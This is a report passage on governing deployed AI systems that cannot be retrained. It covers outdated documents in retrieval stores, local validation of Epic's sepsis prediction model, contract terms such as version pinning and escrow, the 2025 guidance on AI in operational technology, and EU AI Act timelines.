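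The model may also receive the right passage and still answer from its training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, as opposed to an inter-context conflict between two supplied documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influenced models' answers least on facts that change over time or are disputed. This is a problem because changing facts are the main reason for supplying text. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the 97–100% that Ahmed and colleagues found, unless their one-line documents account for the difference.

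Models may now follow the text incompletely more often than they refuse outright to follow it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an earlier recommendation together with text from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases. Its answer was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and included everything that mattered in the revision in 77.9%. Common faults in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, were leaving out an important condition or misstating how strong or certain a recommendation was. Qwen3-4B also kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, but this may have come from the old recommendation in the prompt rather than from training.

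Another AI model marked these answers, but two clinicians checked 300 of them. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised text cut outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly improve completeness.

### Who owns, dates and tests the store

The owner should be the office responsible for the rules, such as a hospital's medicines committee or an agency's policy unit. IT staff can see that a file is old, but they can't be expected to know that a court or a medical society has overturned the rules in it. If the product comes with the developer's own library of guidelines, the deployer still needs someone to check which editions it contains.

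Models need more than a document's publication date to judge whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on the same old document as of two dates, one when it was still valid and a later one when it was not. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the limit and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

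Each document in the store should carry the date it took effect, the date it ceased to apply and the name of its replacement. Nobody knows the end date when a document is added, so the owner has to follow the bodies that issue the rules and fill in the date when a replacement appears. Ahmed and colleagues found that a search that favoured recent documents reduced errors by 5 to 10 points when the dates were right, but could favour outdated documents when they were wrong.

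To test the store, the owner can keep a list of questions about recently changed rules, with the old and new answer to each, and run them whenever a document changes. The owner can then trace an old answer to a particular document or a failed search. Much of this can be automated, as *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, by Propel, a company that makes software for people on benefits, shows for factual knowledge of SNAP. The owner should also put an old rule back into a copy of the store to see whether the system repeats it. *RAGStress* does something similar on a larger scale, adding false facts, contradictions and wrong numbers at three levels of severity and measuring how far accuracy falls.

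### When the system acts on what it knows

An outdated answer from an assistant may do no harm if the caseworker who receives it has read the latest notice. An agent that prescribes, dispatches or pays removes this human check, which kept many harmful recommendations out of the final notes in the Kenyan clinics. If a monthly benefit rises by $10 and an agent pays 10,000 households at the old rate, it underpays them by a total of $100,000 before anyone complains. A dispatching agent with an outdated list of stroke units may send an ambulance to one that has closed, and correcting the list later cannot undo the delay in treatment.

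Volume adds to the problem. Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP?* warns that AI agents filling in benefit forms could, if deployed haphazardly, generate millions of poor applications for already overburdened agencies. The agents' mistakes also enter records that later decisions may rely on.

An agent that pays claims may need old rules as well as new ones, because a claim for last March has to use the rate in force last March. Guan, Jin and colleagues found that models were about a quarter to a half as accurate on historical guidance as on current guidance. GPT-5 reached 52% on historical guidance with the better of two sets of search tools. Deleting superseded documents would protect an adviser that only handles questions about today's rules, but it would leave the claims agent without a rule it needs. The claims agent's document store has to keep old versions with their start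 and end dates, and the software should pass on only the versions in force on the date the claim covers.

Having ordinary software read doses and payment rates from a dated table is safer than having a language model recall them or find them in a passage. If no rule covers the date in question, the agent should stop and hand the case to a person. In operational technology, where a wrong action can damage equipment or injure people, official guidance warns against leaving safety decisions to language models.

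## Testing a system on local cases before relying on it

Local validation means measuring how well a model works on the deployer's own cases, which a deployer can do even if it can't retrain the model. It requires the model's outputs and a record of what happened in enough cases, but not access to the model's parameters. The developer's figures are a poor substitute because they come from other organisations' cases and may be based on a different definition of success. The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts the University of Michigan paused in April 2020, is a well-documented example.

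### The first Epic model

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case of sepsis.

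The researchers traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

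Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so part of its score reflected what a doctor already suspected. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later Michigan study that measured this effect. The model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

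Epic disputed the 2021 findings. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients, had left out the fine-tuning required before deployment, and had overlooked 183 patients whom the model would probably have identified and clinicians might have missed. Those 183 do appear in the Michigan paper, as septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged one such patient for every 38 alerts, a rate that some hospitals might accept.

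The point about tuning is harder to accept. If the model needed tuning at each hospital, a hospital could not use Epic's own figures to predict how well it would work there. Hospitals could also do little to fit the model to their own patients beyond changing the alert threshold, as Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond One-Time Validation*.

Some hospitals still reported good results. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes how one team randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard care with or without Epic's warning. After five months, the team decided it would be unethical to withhold the warning from other emergency patients. This is the implementers' own account, and they give much of the credit to their work on how staff respond to an alert.

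According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier evaluations of version 1.

Even a careful local test would soon have been out of date. Michigan's validation data ended in October 2019, six months before the university paused the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals and found 58% more per day in the fifth week after the first COVID-19 case than three weeks before that case. The share of patients who set off alerts was generally higher at larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied more, so the average was a poor guide for any one hospital.

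### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. In a statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic called this a current international consensus definition. Epic also changed how it supplies the model. It sets the design and inputs, and each customer fits the parameters to its own past records before switching the model on.

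In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. They compared results across the health systems using, for each one, the score threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
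| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, and the AUC Epic reported, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time. But a hospital could not have worked out its threshold from that AUC. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

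Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. A hospital with a faster laboratory would exclude fewer cases, but it would need a local test to find out how many.

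The model may have looked more accurate in the study than it was, because staff were already acting on version 2's alerts, and an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses to identify a case. A hospital can avoid this problem in its own test.

### Fixing the use and the outcome

A local test should start with a written statement of the system's intended use, covering who will act on the output, for which cases, and how much warning they need. A water company, for example, has to say whether it wants to find mains that have already burst or mains that may burst within a year, because it would check the results against different records.

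In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, using three standard definitions of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

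The choice of patients had an even larger effect. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the patients who did. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

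### Collecting cases and setting limits

The deployer next collects past cases, ideally every case from a recent period, because people who choose cases by hand tend to choose clear ones. The system should receive only what the record contained at the moment of each prediction, so a ten o'clock score must not use a laboratory result that arrived at noon. Whoever decides which cases were positive should not see the scores before deciding. To identify sepsis cases, Dutta and colleagues used a computer query and then checked 35 randomly chosen records by hand.

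Cases used to fit the model can't also be used to test it. Mass General Brigham fitted version 2 to records from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. In public services, the outcomes needed for a test may be missing. A benefits agency knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigated that claim, so it would have to investigate a random sample of the rest to estimate how many fraudulent claims the system misses.

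The deployer should choose its performance measures and write down the limits it will accept before anyone sees the results. For a sepsis alert, it might require a sensitivity of at least 80%, no more than eight patients examined per case found, and a median warning time of at least two hours. Otherwise, a buyer who likes the product can quote the AUC of 0.94 under one definition, while a sceptic can quote the 0.85 under another.

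Geneva University Hospitals, which handles more than 230,000 digital pathology slides a year, follows this order for software it builds itself. In *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools*, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) describe a project plan that states the expected performance in numbers before development begins. They also say that laboratories must verify every diagnostic test locally, including tests a regulator has cleared.

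### How many cases are enough

For sensitivity, the number that matters is how many positive cases the deployer has. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

positive cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the sensitivity the deployer expects and d is the margin of error it will accept. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, the deployer needs 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or 196, positive cases. If 5% of patients have the condition, it needs about 3,900 patients to find that many.

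| Positive cases | Margin around 85% | Patients needed at 5% prevalence | Patients needed at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±10 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±7 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 196 | ±5 points | 3,920 | 19,600 |
| 784 | ±2.5 points | 15,680 | 78,400 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If the deployer's acceptance limit is a sensitivity of at least 80%, a result of 85% from 50 cases doesn't show that the system meets it, because the true figure could be as low as 75%. Even a perfect score can mislead, because a system that catches 90% of cases in the long run has about a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30.

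The same arithmetic applies to each subgroup. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points in each of four age bands, a hospital needs 196 positive cases in every band, or 784 in all. Few hospitals have that many cases for small groups. Mass General Brigham had only 36 Sepsis-3 cases among patients it recorded as multiracial or of another race, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points. The deployer should report such a result as uncertain, since failing to find a difference among 36 cases is weak evidence that none exists.

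Subgroups should also cover places and equipment. In the study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity except those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. But at Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A utility could make the same comparison between districts or types of pump.

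### The silent trial

If the system passes on past cases, the deployer runs it on live ones without letting its output affect decisions. Mass General Brigham's test was a silent trial of this kind. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months. The record system stored the scores where clinicians could not see them, so staff could not change their behaviour in response. This avoids the weakness in the study of four systems.

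A silent trial also checks things that can't be tested on old records, such as whether the live feed delivers each input on time and in the right units. The trial should last long enough to collect the number of positive cases given by the formula. At 100 patients a day and 5% prevalence, collecting 196 would take about 39 days.

Patients get no benefit from a useful alert while the trial runs. This is a serious objection for a team with good evidence that the alert helps, like the one that stopped withholding Epic's warning. It is a weaker objection when the evidence comes only from the developer. A hospital replacing an existing alert has a different problem, because it can't switch off the one staff already depend on. The four health systems said this made it infeasible to test both Epic versions silently. They switched to version 2 and kept version 1 running unseen, which at least let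 them compare the two on the same patients.

### Matching the threshold to the staff

The silent trial shows how many alerts each threshold would produce. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity under Sepsis-3. It caught 82% of cases, but 21% of all encounters reached it, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the alerts would take about 42 hours of work a day, and sensitivity and specificity do not measure whether staff have that time.

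A more practical method is to start with the number of alerts that staff can answer in a day and find the lowest threshold that keeps alerts within that number. The deployer then checks the sensitivity at that threshold against the minimum it wrote down earlier. If the sensitivity is too low, the deployer can hire more staff, use the system for fewer patients or decide not to use it. Lowering the minimum at this stage would defeat the purpose of writing it down.

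Separate thresholds for different groups may help, though not always by much. For patients admitted through the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found the best balance at a score of 18. At that threshold, about one alert in five was right, but 36% of these patients still reached it. A hospital that plans to mute repeated alerts should include the muting in its test. In the study of four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

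### Recording the version and naming the events

The test report should identify what the deployer tested: the model version, the threshold, the muting rules, the source of each input and the definition of the outcome. A product name is not enough, because organisations may use different versions of the same product. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2 for real-time prediction and more than 100 still using version 1. Hospitals on version 2 also have different parameters, because each has fitted the model to its own records. For a language model product, the report should include the system prompt and the state of the document store.

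It should also list the events that will require a repeat. Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom come from device manufacturing, propose three kinds of trigger: a fixed schedule, which can be more frequent at first; particular events, such as a safety incident or a change in equipment or procedures; and warning signs from continuous surveillance. For a hospital, the list of events might include:

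- a new scanner or new scanner software, like the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate
- a new record system, or a change in how staff record an input
- a new laboratory method, or a change in how quickly results arrive
- a new group of patients, such as those of a cancer unit that has just opened
- a new definition of the outcome
- a new version of the model

The people who know about these changes in advance often work in purchasing or engineering and may not know that an AI system depends on the equipment. The hospital can add a question to the form used to approve such changes, asking which AI systems receive data from the equipment. It can then run the old and new machines side by side and compare the scores before removing the old one.

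### One external study or repeated local tests

Many buyers rely on external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that this is the wrong standard. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and a result from one hospital in one year may not hold elsewhere or later. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which differs between hospitals.

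Their strongest argument is that a model whose inputs include how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order, shouldn't be expected to transfer to other hospitals. They write that if a tool for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They propose that each site test the model before use, first on past data and then on current patients without using its output in their care, and repeat the test over time.

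The proposal also relies on retraining the model when a test goes badly, which the deployer of a fixed system can't do alone. Such a deployer can use a local test mainly to decide whether and where to use the system, and at what threshold.

Local tests should not entirely replace external studies. The 2021 Michigan study was a local test for Michigan and an external one for every other customer. After criticism of the model's local performance, Epic announced that it would fit the model to each hospital. If Michigan had kept its results private, other hospitals would have had to discover the same faults for themselves. An external study can help a buyer reject a poor product before signing a contract, and a local test can then show whether a promising one works on the buyer's own cases.

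### Small hospitals

The main practical objection to local validation is that many hospitals have too few cases and no one to analyse them. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, an American category of small hospitals far from any other. Together they recorded 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months. At that rate they would need ten to eleven months to reach 196 cases. If the cases were evenly split, each hospital alone would need nearly two years, and its equipment or the model version might have changed by then.

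Regional testing can solve much of the problem of having too few local cases. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study of a tool that predicts when patients will get worse, covered 13,737 patients at eight hospitals in the American Midwest, including rural and community hospitals. Hospitals can test together without sharing patient records. In the 2026 study of the Epic model, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results.

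A shared laboratory, perhaps at a university hospital, could help small hospitals that lack the staff to test a system themselves. It would write the analysis once and help each hospital run it. A registry could collect the results by model version, threshold and type of hospital, so that a rural hospital could look up results from similar hospitals. Both would need funding, and a registry would also need hospitals to report bad results as readily as good ones.

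Pooled results have limits, since the threshold for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across only four health systems. But even a small hospital can measure its own alert volume, because every patient counts, with or without sepsis. If about 21% of patients set off an alert, a silent trial with 1,000 patients measures that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. The hospital could use a sensitivity estimate from similar hospitals in the region and run its own trial to check the workload and the data feed.

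### How much testing takes place

American hospitals report more testing than they used to. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of the hospitals that used it in 2024 said they had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after putting it into use. An analysis of the 2023 survey, which MedTech Dive covered, found that only 61% had tested accuracy on local data and 44% had tested for bias.

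Some of that rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted, and both relied on hospitals' own reports. The answers also give little indication of how good the testing was. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* of 25 health system executives, methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots, and some executives said that validation was difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's platform. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were still more likely to test locally.

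Tests of accuracy don't measure whether patients do better. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and 3 had been assessed on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. Lunde searched one trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and one database of papers, PubMed, so may have missed trials registered elsewhere or papers that don't name the product. The search would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested for their effect on patients.

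The Epic model has the same gap, despite all the studies of its accuracy. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that suggests better patient outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

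## What to secure from the developer by contract and by law

A deployer has the most influence over a developer before signing the contract. A year later, the deployer may have trained its staff on the system and connected it to its records, and it can't take the model to another company for repair. The contract therefore has to state what the developer will do when the model changes, gets worse or goes out of support. As of late 2026, legislation covers only some of these events.

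### Terms to ask for

| Term | What the developer agrees to do | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes and faults | Warn the deployer before changing the model, and promptly pass on faults found at any customer | The deployer relies on tests of a version that is no longer running |
| Version pinning | Keep supplying one named version until an agreed date | A hosted model changes overnight |
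| Logs | Provide each input, output and version number | No one can work out why the system gave a harmful answer |
| Permission to test and publish | Allow local tests and the release of results | A confidentiality clause hides poor results from other buyers |
| Repair deadline | Correct an agreed kind of fault within a set time | The developer acknowledges a fault and leaves it for next year's release |
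| Rollback | Restore the previous version on request | A bad update stays in service during an investigation |
| Offline operation | Let the system run without a connection to the developer | A network failure stops the service |
| Off switch | Let the deployer disable any AI feature alone | An unwanted AI feature arrives in an ordinary software update |
| Retirement notice | Announce the end of a version well ahead | The version disappears before the deployer has tested a replacement |
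| Data export | Hand over logs, settings and outcome records in a usable format | The deployer can't test a competing product on its own history |
| Escrow | Deposit a working copy with a third party | The developer's insolvency ends the service |

The notice period should leave time for a new local test. A hospital needs 74 days if the silent trial takes 39 days, as in the earlier example, followed by three weeks to check the records and two weeks to train staff. With only 30 days' notice, it would have to run an untested version or stop using the system. Small hospitals collect cases much more slowly, so they may need the current version pinned for a year or more, or results from similar hospitals.

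Pinning the product's version does not necessarily fix the model underneath it. If the product calls a foundation model that another company hosts, the developer can promise only what its own contract with that company allows, so the deployer should ask when that contract ends. The pin should also cover the system prompt, the threshold and any backup model. It should not be absolute, because it would then keep a version with a known security hole in service. The contract can allow urgent security fixes at once, provided the developer describes each fix and does not change the learned parameters.

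Logs should include the raw score as well as the alert. With alerts alone, a hospital can count how often the system issued one but can't work out which cases would have triggered an alert at a different threshold.

The repair deadline is probably the hardest term to write, because the parties must agree on what counts as a fault. At the VA, positive predictive value fell mainly because fewer veterans were admitted to hospital, and a developer could fairly deny that this was a defect in its model. Epic blamed Michigan's poor results partly on the researchers' choice of threshold. The contract should therefore specify the outcome definition, the threshold, the number of cases and who will count them. The limits the deployer wrote down before its local test can serve as the standard.

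Different remedies also need different deadlines. After the scanner upgrade in north-east Scotland, the AI's developer only had to calculate new thresholds, which takes much less work than retraining. Retraining may also need a regulator's review, unless the regulator has already authorised the change under a predetermined change control plan. If a sepsis system starts to miss two more patients a week than its limit allows, it would miss about 26 more by the end of a 90-day repair deadline. The contract should specify what happens until the repair arrives, for example that the deployer may switch to its fallback and stop paying.

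### What escrow can and cannot do

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's insolvency. For ordinary software, the deposit is usually source code, which another programmer can read and repair. A model's weights (its learned parameters) are much less useful for repair, because no one can read them and correct the part that misjudges patients with a new disease.

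Escrow of the model's weights can let the deployer keep running the version it has tested while it looks for a replacement. The deposit should also contain the code that runs the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the settings, and some reference cases with their expected outputs. Without these, the weights may be unusable, or the restored model may run but give wrong scores, as it might if the missing code converted temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

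Retraining would also require the training data, the labels, a record of the training method and people who can use them. A developer that trained on patient records under licence may have no right to deposit those records. The manufacturer keeps the regulatory authorisation, so a hospital that takes over a medical product needs legal advice before it relies on the released copy. Without retraining, the copy will become more out of date, as any fixed model does.

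The value of escrow depends heavily on the type of model. The weights of a logistic regression like the VA's could fit in a spreadsheet. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so the deployer would have to buy or rent specialised hardware to run it. If the product relies on another company's hosted model, the product's developer has no weights to deposit, and the deployer may do better to secure the right to move its prompts and documents to a different model.

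After each update, someone should restore the deposit on a clean machine and run the reference cases. Insolvency law can also delay or prevent a release, so before the deployer pays for the arrangement, its lawyers should check the trigger events.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

Utilities can start from an official list of demands in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published it on 3 December 2025. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK took part, and BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed.

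The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular industrial use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Six of its recommendations concern what owners should demand from vendors.

- **Contract details.** The vendor states explicitly which AI features the product has and what they do.
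- **Supply chain.** The vendor provides a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components) and says where the models come from and who hosts them.
- **Notification.** The vendor discloses any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual security flaws.
- **Data use.** A policy sets out where operational data goes and whether the vendor may train on it.
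- **Connectivity.** The owner asks whether the product can run on its premises or without continuous access to the internet.
- **Control.** The contract specifies when AI features can be turned on or off, and the operator has control.

Of the six terms, notification is the most valuable for a fixed system, because a model can give bad advice without any security flaw. But none of the six covers repair, and CISA and ASD's ACSC do not tell owners to ask for a repair deadline, a pinned version, rollback or escrow. Elsewhere they advise operators to keep refining their models with new operational data, which the deployer of a fixed system can't do alone. A utility that uses the list should add the repair terms itself.

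The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access to that network. An attacker who took over the AI system would have no easy path to the pumps. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The guidance places AI uses on the Purdue Model, a common way of ranking industrial equipment from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that staff have exported from the control network. The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions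 on its own and can invent plausible but false information.

"Safety" here means physical safety, such as preventing an explosion or a chemical release. The statement does not rule out a language model that summarises maintenance reports, but a false summary can lead an engineer to make an unsafe decision. The agencies recognise this risk when they warn about false information reaching decision makers. A utility therefore has to trace where the summary goes, and treat it as part of a safety decision if an engineer will act on it without checking the original readings.

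Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits. The agencies give no numbers for these thresholds, which is reasonable because their guidance covers both dams and traffic lights. Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. But it specifies only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures. A utility could not use those targets to decide when to switch the system off, because downtime figures arrive months late and depend on much besides the AI.

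A usable threshold might be "return to the fixed maintenance schedule after two missed failures in a year, or three false alarms in a month". To make this possible, the contract must let the operator disable the AI without the vendor's help and without losing the rest of the product. Staff must also know how to run the plant manually. The guidance warns that they may lose manual skills, and suggests training them to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see and hear.

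### Why developers resist, and what small buyers can do

Developers have good reasons to resist some of these terms. A company that hosts a pinned version has to keep hardware running for it and fix its security holes, and supporting 50 different versions for 50 customers would be very expensive. A repair deadline can make the developer answerable for faults caused by things outside its control, such as new scanner software. Retraining to suit one hospital may make the model worse at another. An offline copy is easier to steal, and the developer may learn less from it about how the product performs.

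A developer may also object out of concern for its reputation, fearing that a hospital will publish a badly designed test and that a competitor will quote it. The contract can address this by giving the developer 30 days to comment on a draft, but no veto. A ban on publication protects the developer's sales but deprives every later buyer of findings like Michigan's 2021 results on the Epic Sepsis Model.

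A small hospital should first ask for the terms that are easiest for the developer to grant: notice, logs, permission to test, an off switch and data export. If the developer refuses to pin a version for long, it may still agree to run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks. A one-year contract with an option to renew gives the hospital a chance to renegotiate, and the hospital can make renewal depend on the results of a local test. It also helps to put the terms in the call for bids, because suppliers are more likely to accept them while competing for the contract.

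Small buyers have more bargaining power when they purchase jointly. If 20 hospitals negotiate together, the developer negotiates once and can support one pinned version for all of them. The hospitals can then pool their test results, which would be hard with 20 different versions. However, a fault in that version would affect all of them, and each hospital still needs its own threshold. Public buyers can also use template terms, which bind a developer only once it has signed them. A European network of public buyers has published model contract clauses for AI, and the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, offers a template vendor agreement.

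### Binding rules and their dates

Unlike the guidance on operational technology, the rules below create legal duties, although several bind only one party to the contract or have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
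| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on its wording, with little effect before the dates above |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected products | 11 December 2027, with some reporting duties from 11 September 2026 |
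| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies | Tenders from about October 2025 |
| US certification rule for health records | Developers of certified record software | 1 January 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The provider of a hosted product may hold the logs, so the deployer needs a contract term to get them. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

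*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Some of those data may come from deployers, but the article does not require the provider to share its analysis with them. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider could satisfy the law by withdrawing the system and leaving a hospital without one, so the contract still has to set a deadline for repairs.

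The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules apply first to stand-alone uses, which the National Law Review says include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. They apply later to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

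The postponement does not seem to cover Article 72. *Article 113*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the original Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date only for three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so deployers will probably gain little from it before the high-risk rules begin. Makers of medical devices already have monitoring duties under device law and can build the AI Act's requirements into their existing monitoring systems.

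The exemption for existing systems matters more to deployers of fixed models than the delay. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a company sells its first unit in July 2028, it could still sell identical units to private hospitals in 2032 without meeting the high-risk rules. Retraining the model might count as a significant change and end the exemption, which gives the developer a reason not to retrain an ageing model.

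Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030, when both providers and deployers must comply. A public body that signs a five-year contract in 2026 should therefore require the developer to meet the high-risk rules by that date. A private deployer can ask for the same commitment, but the law does not require the developer to make it.

Some infrastructure systems will never come under these rules. The Omnibus excludes AI that only improves efficiency, convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that lowers a water company's electricity bill may therefore fall outside the definition, but not if its failure could contaminate the supply.

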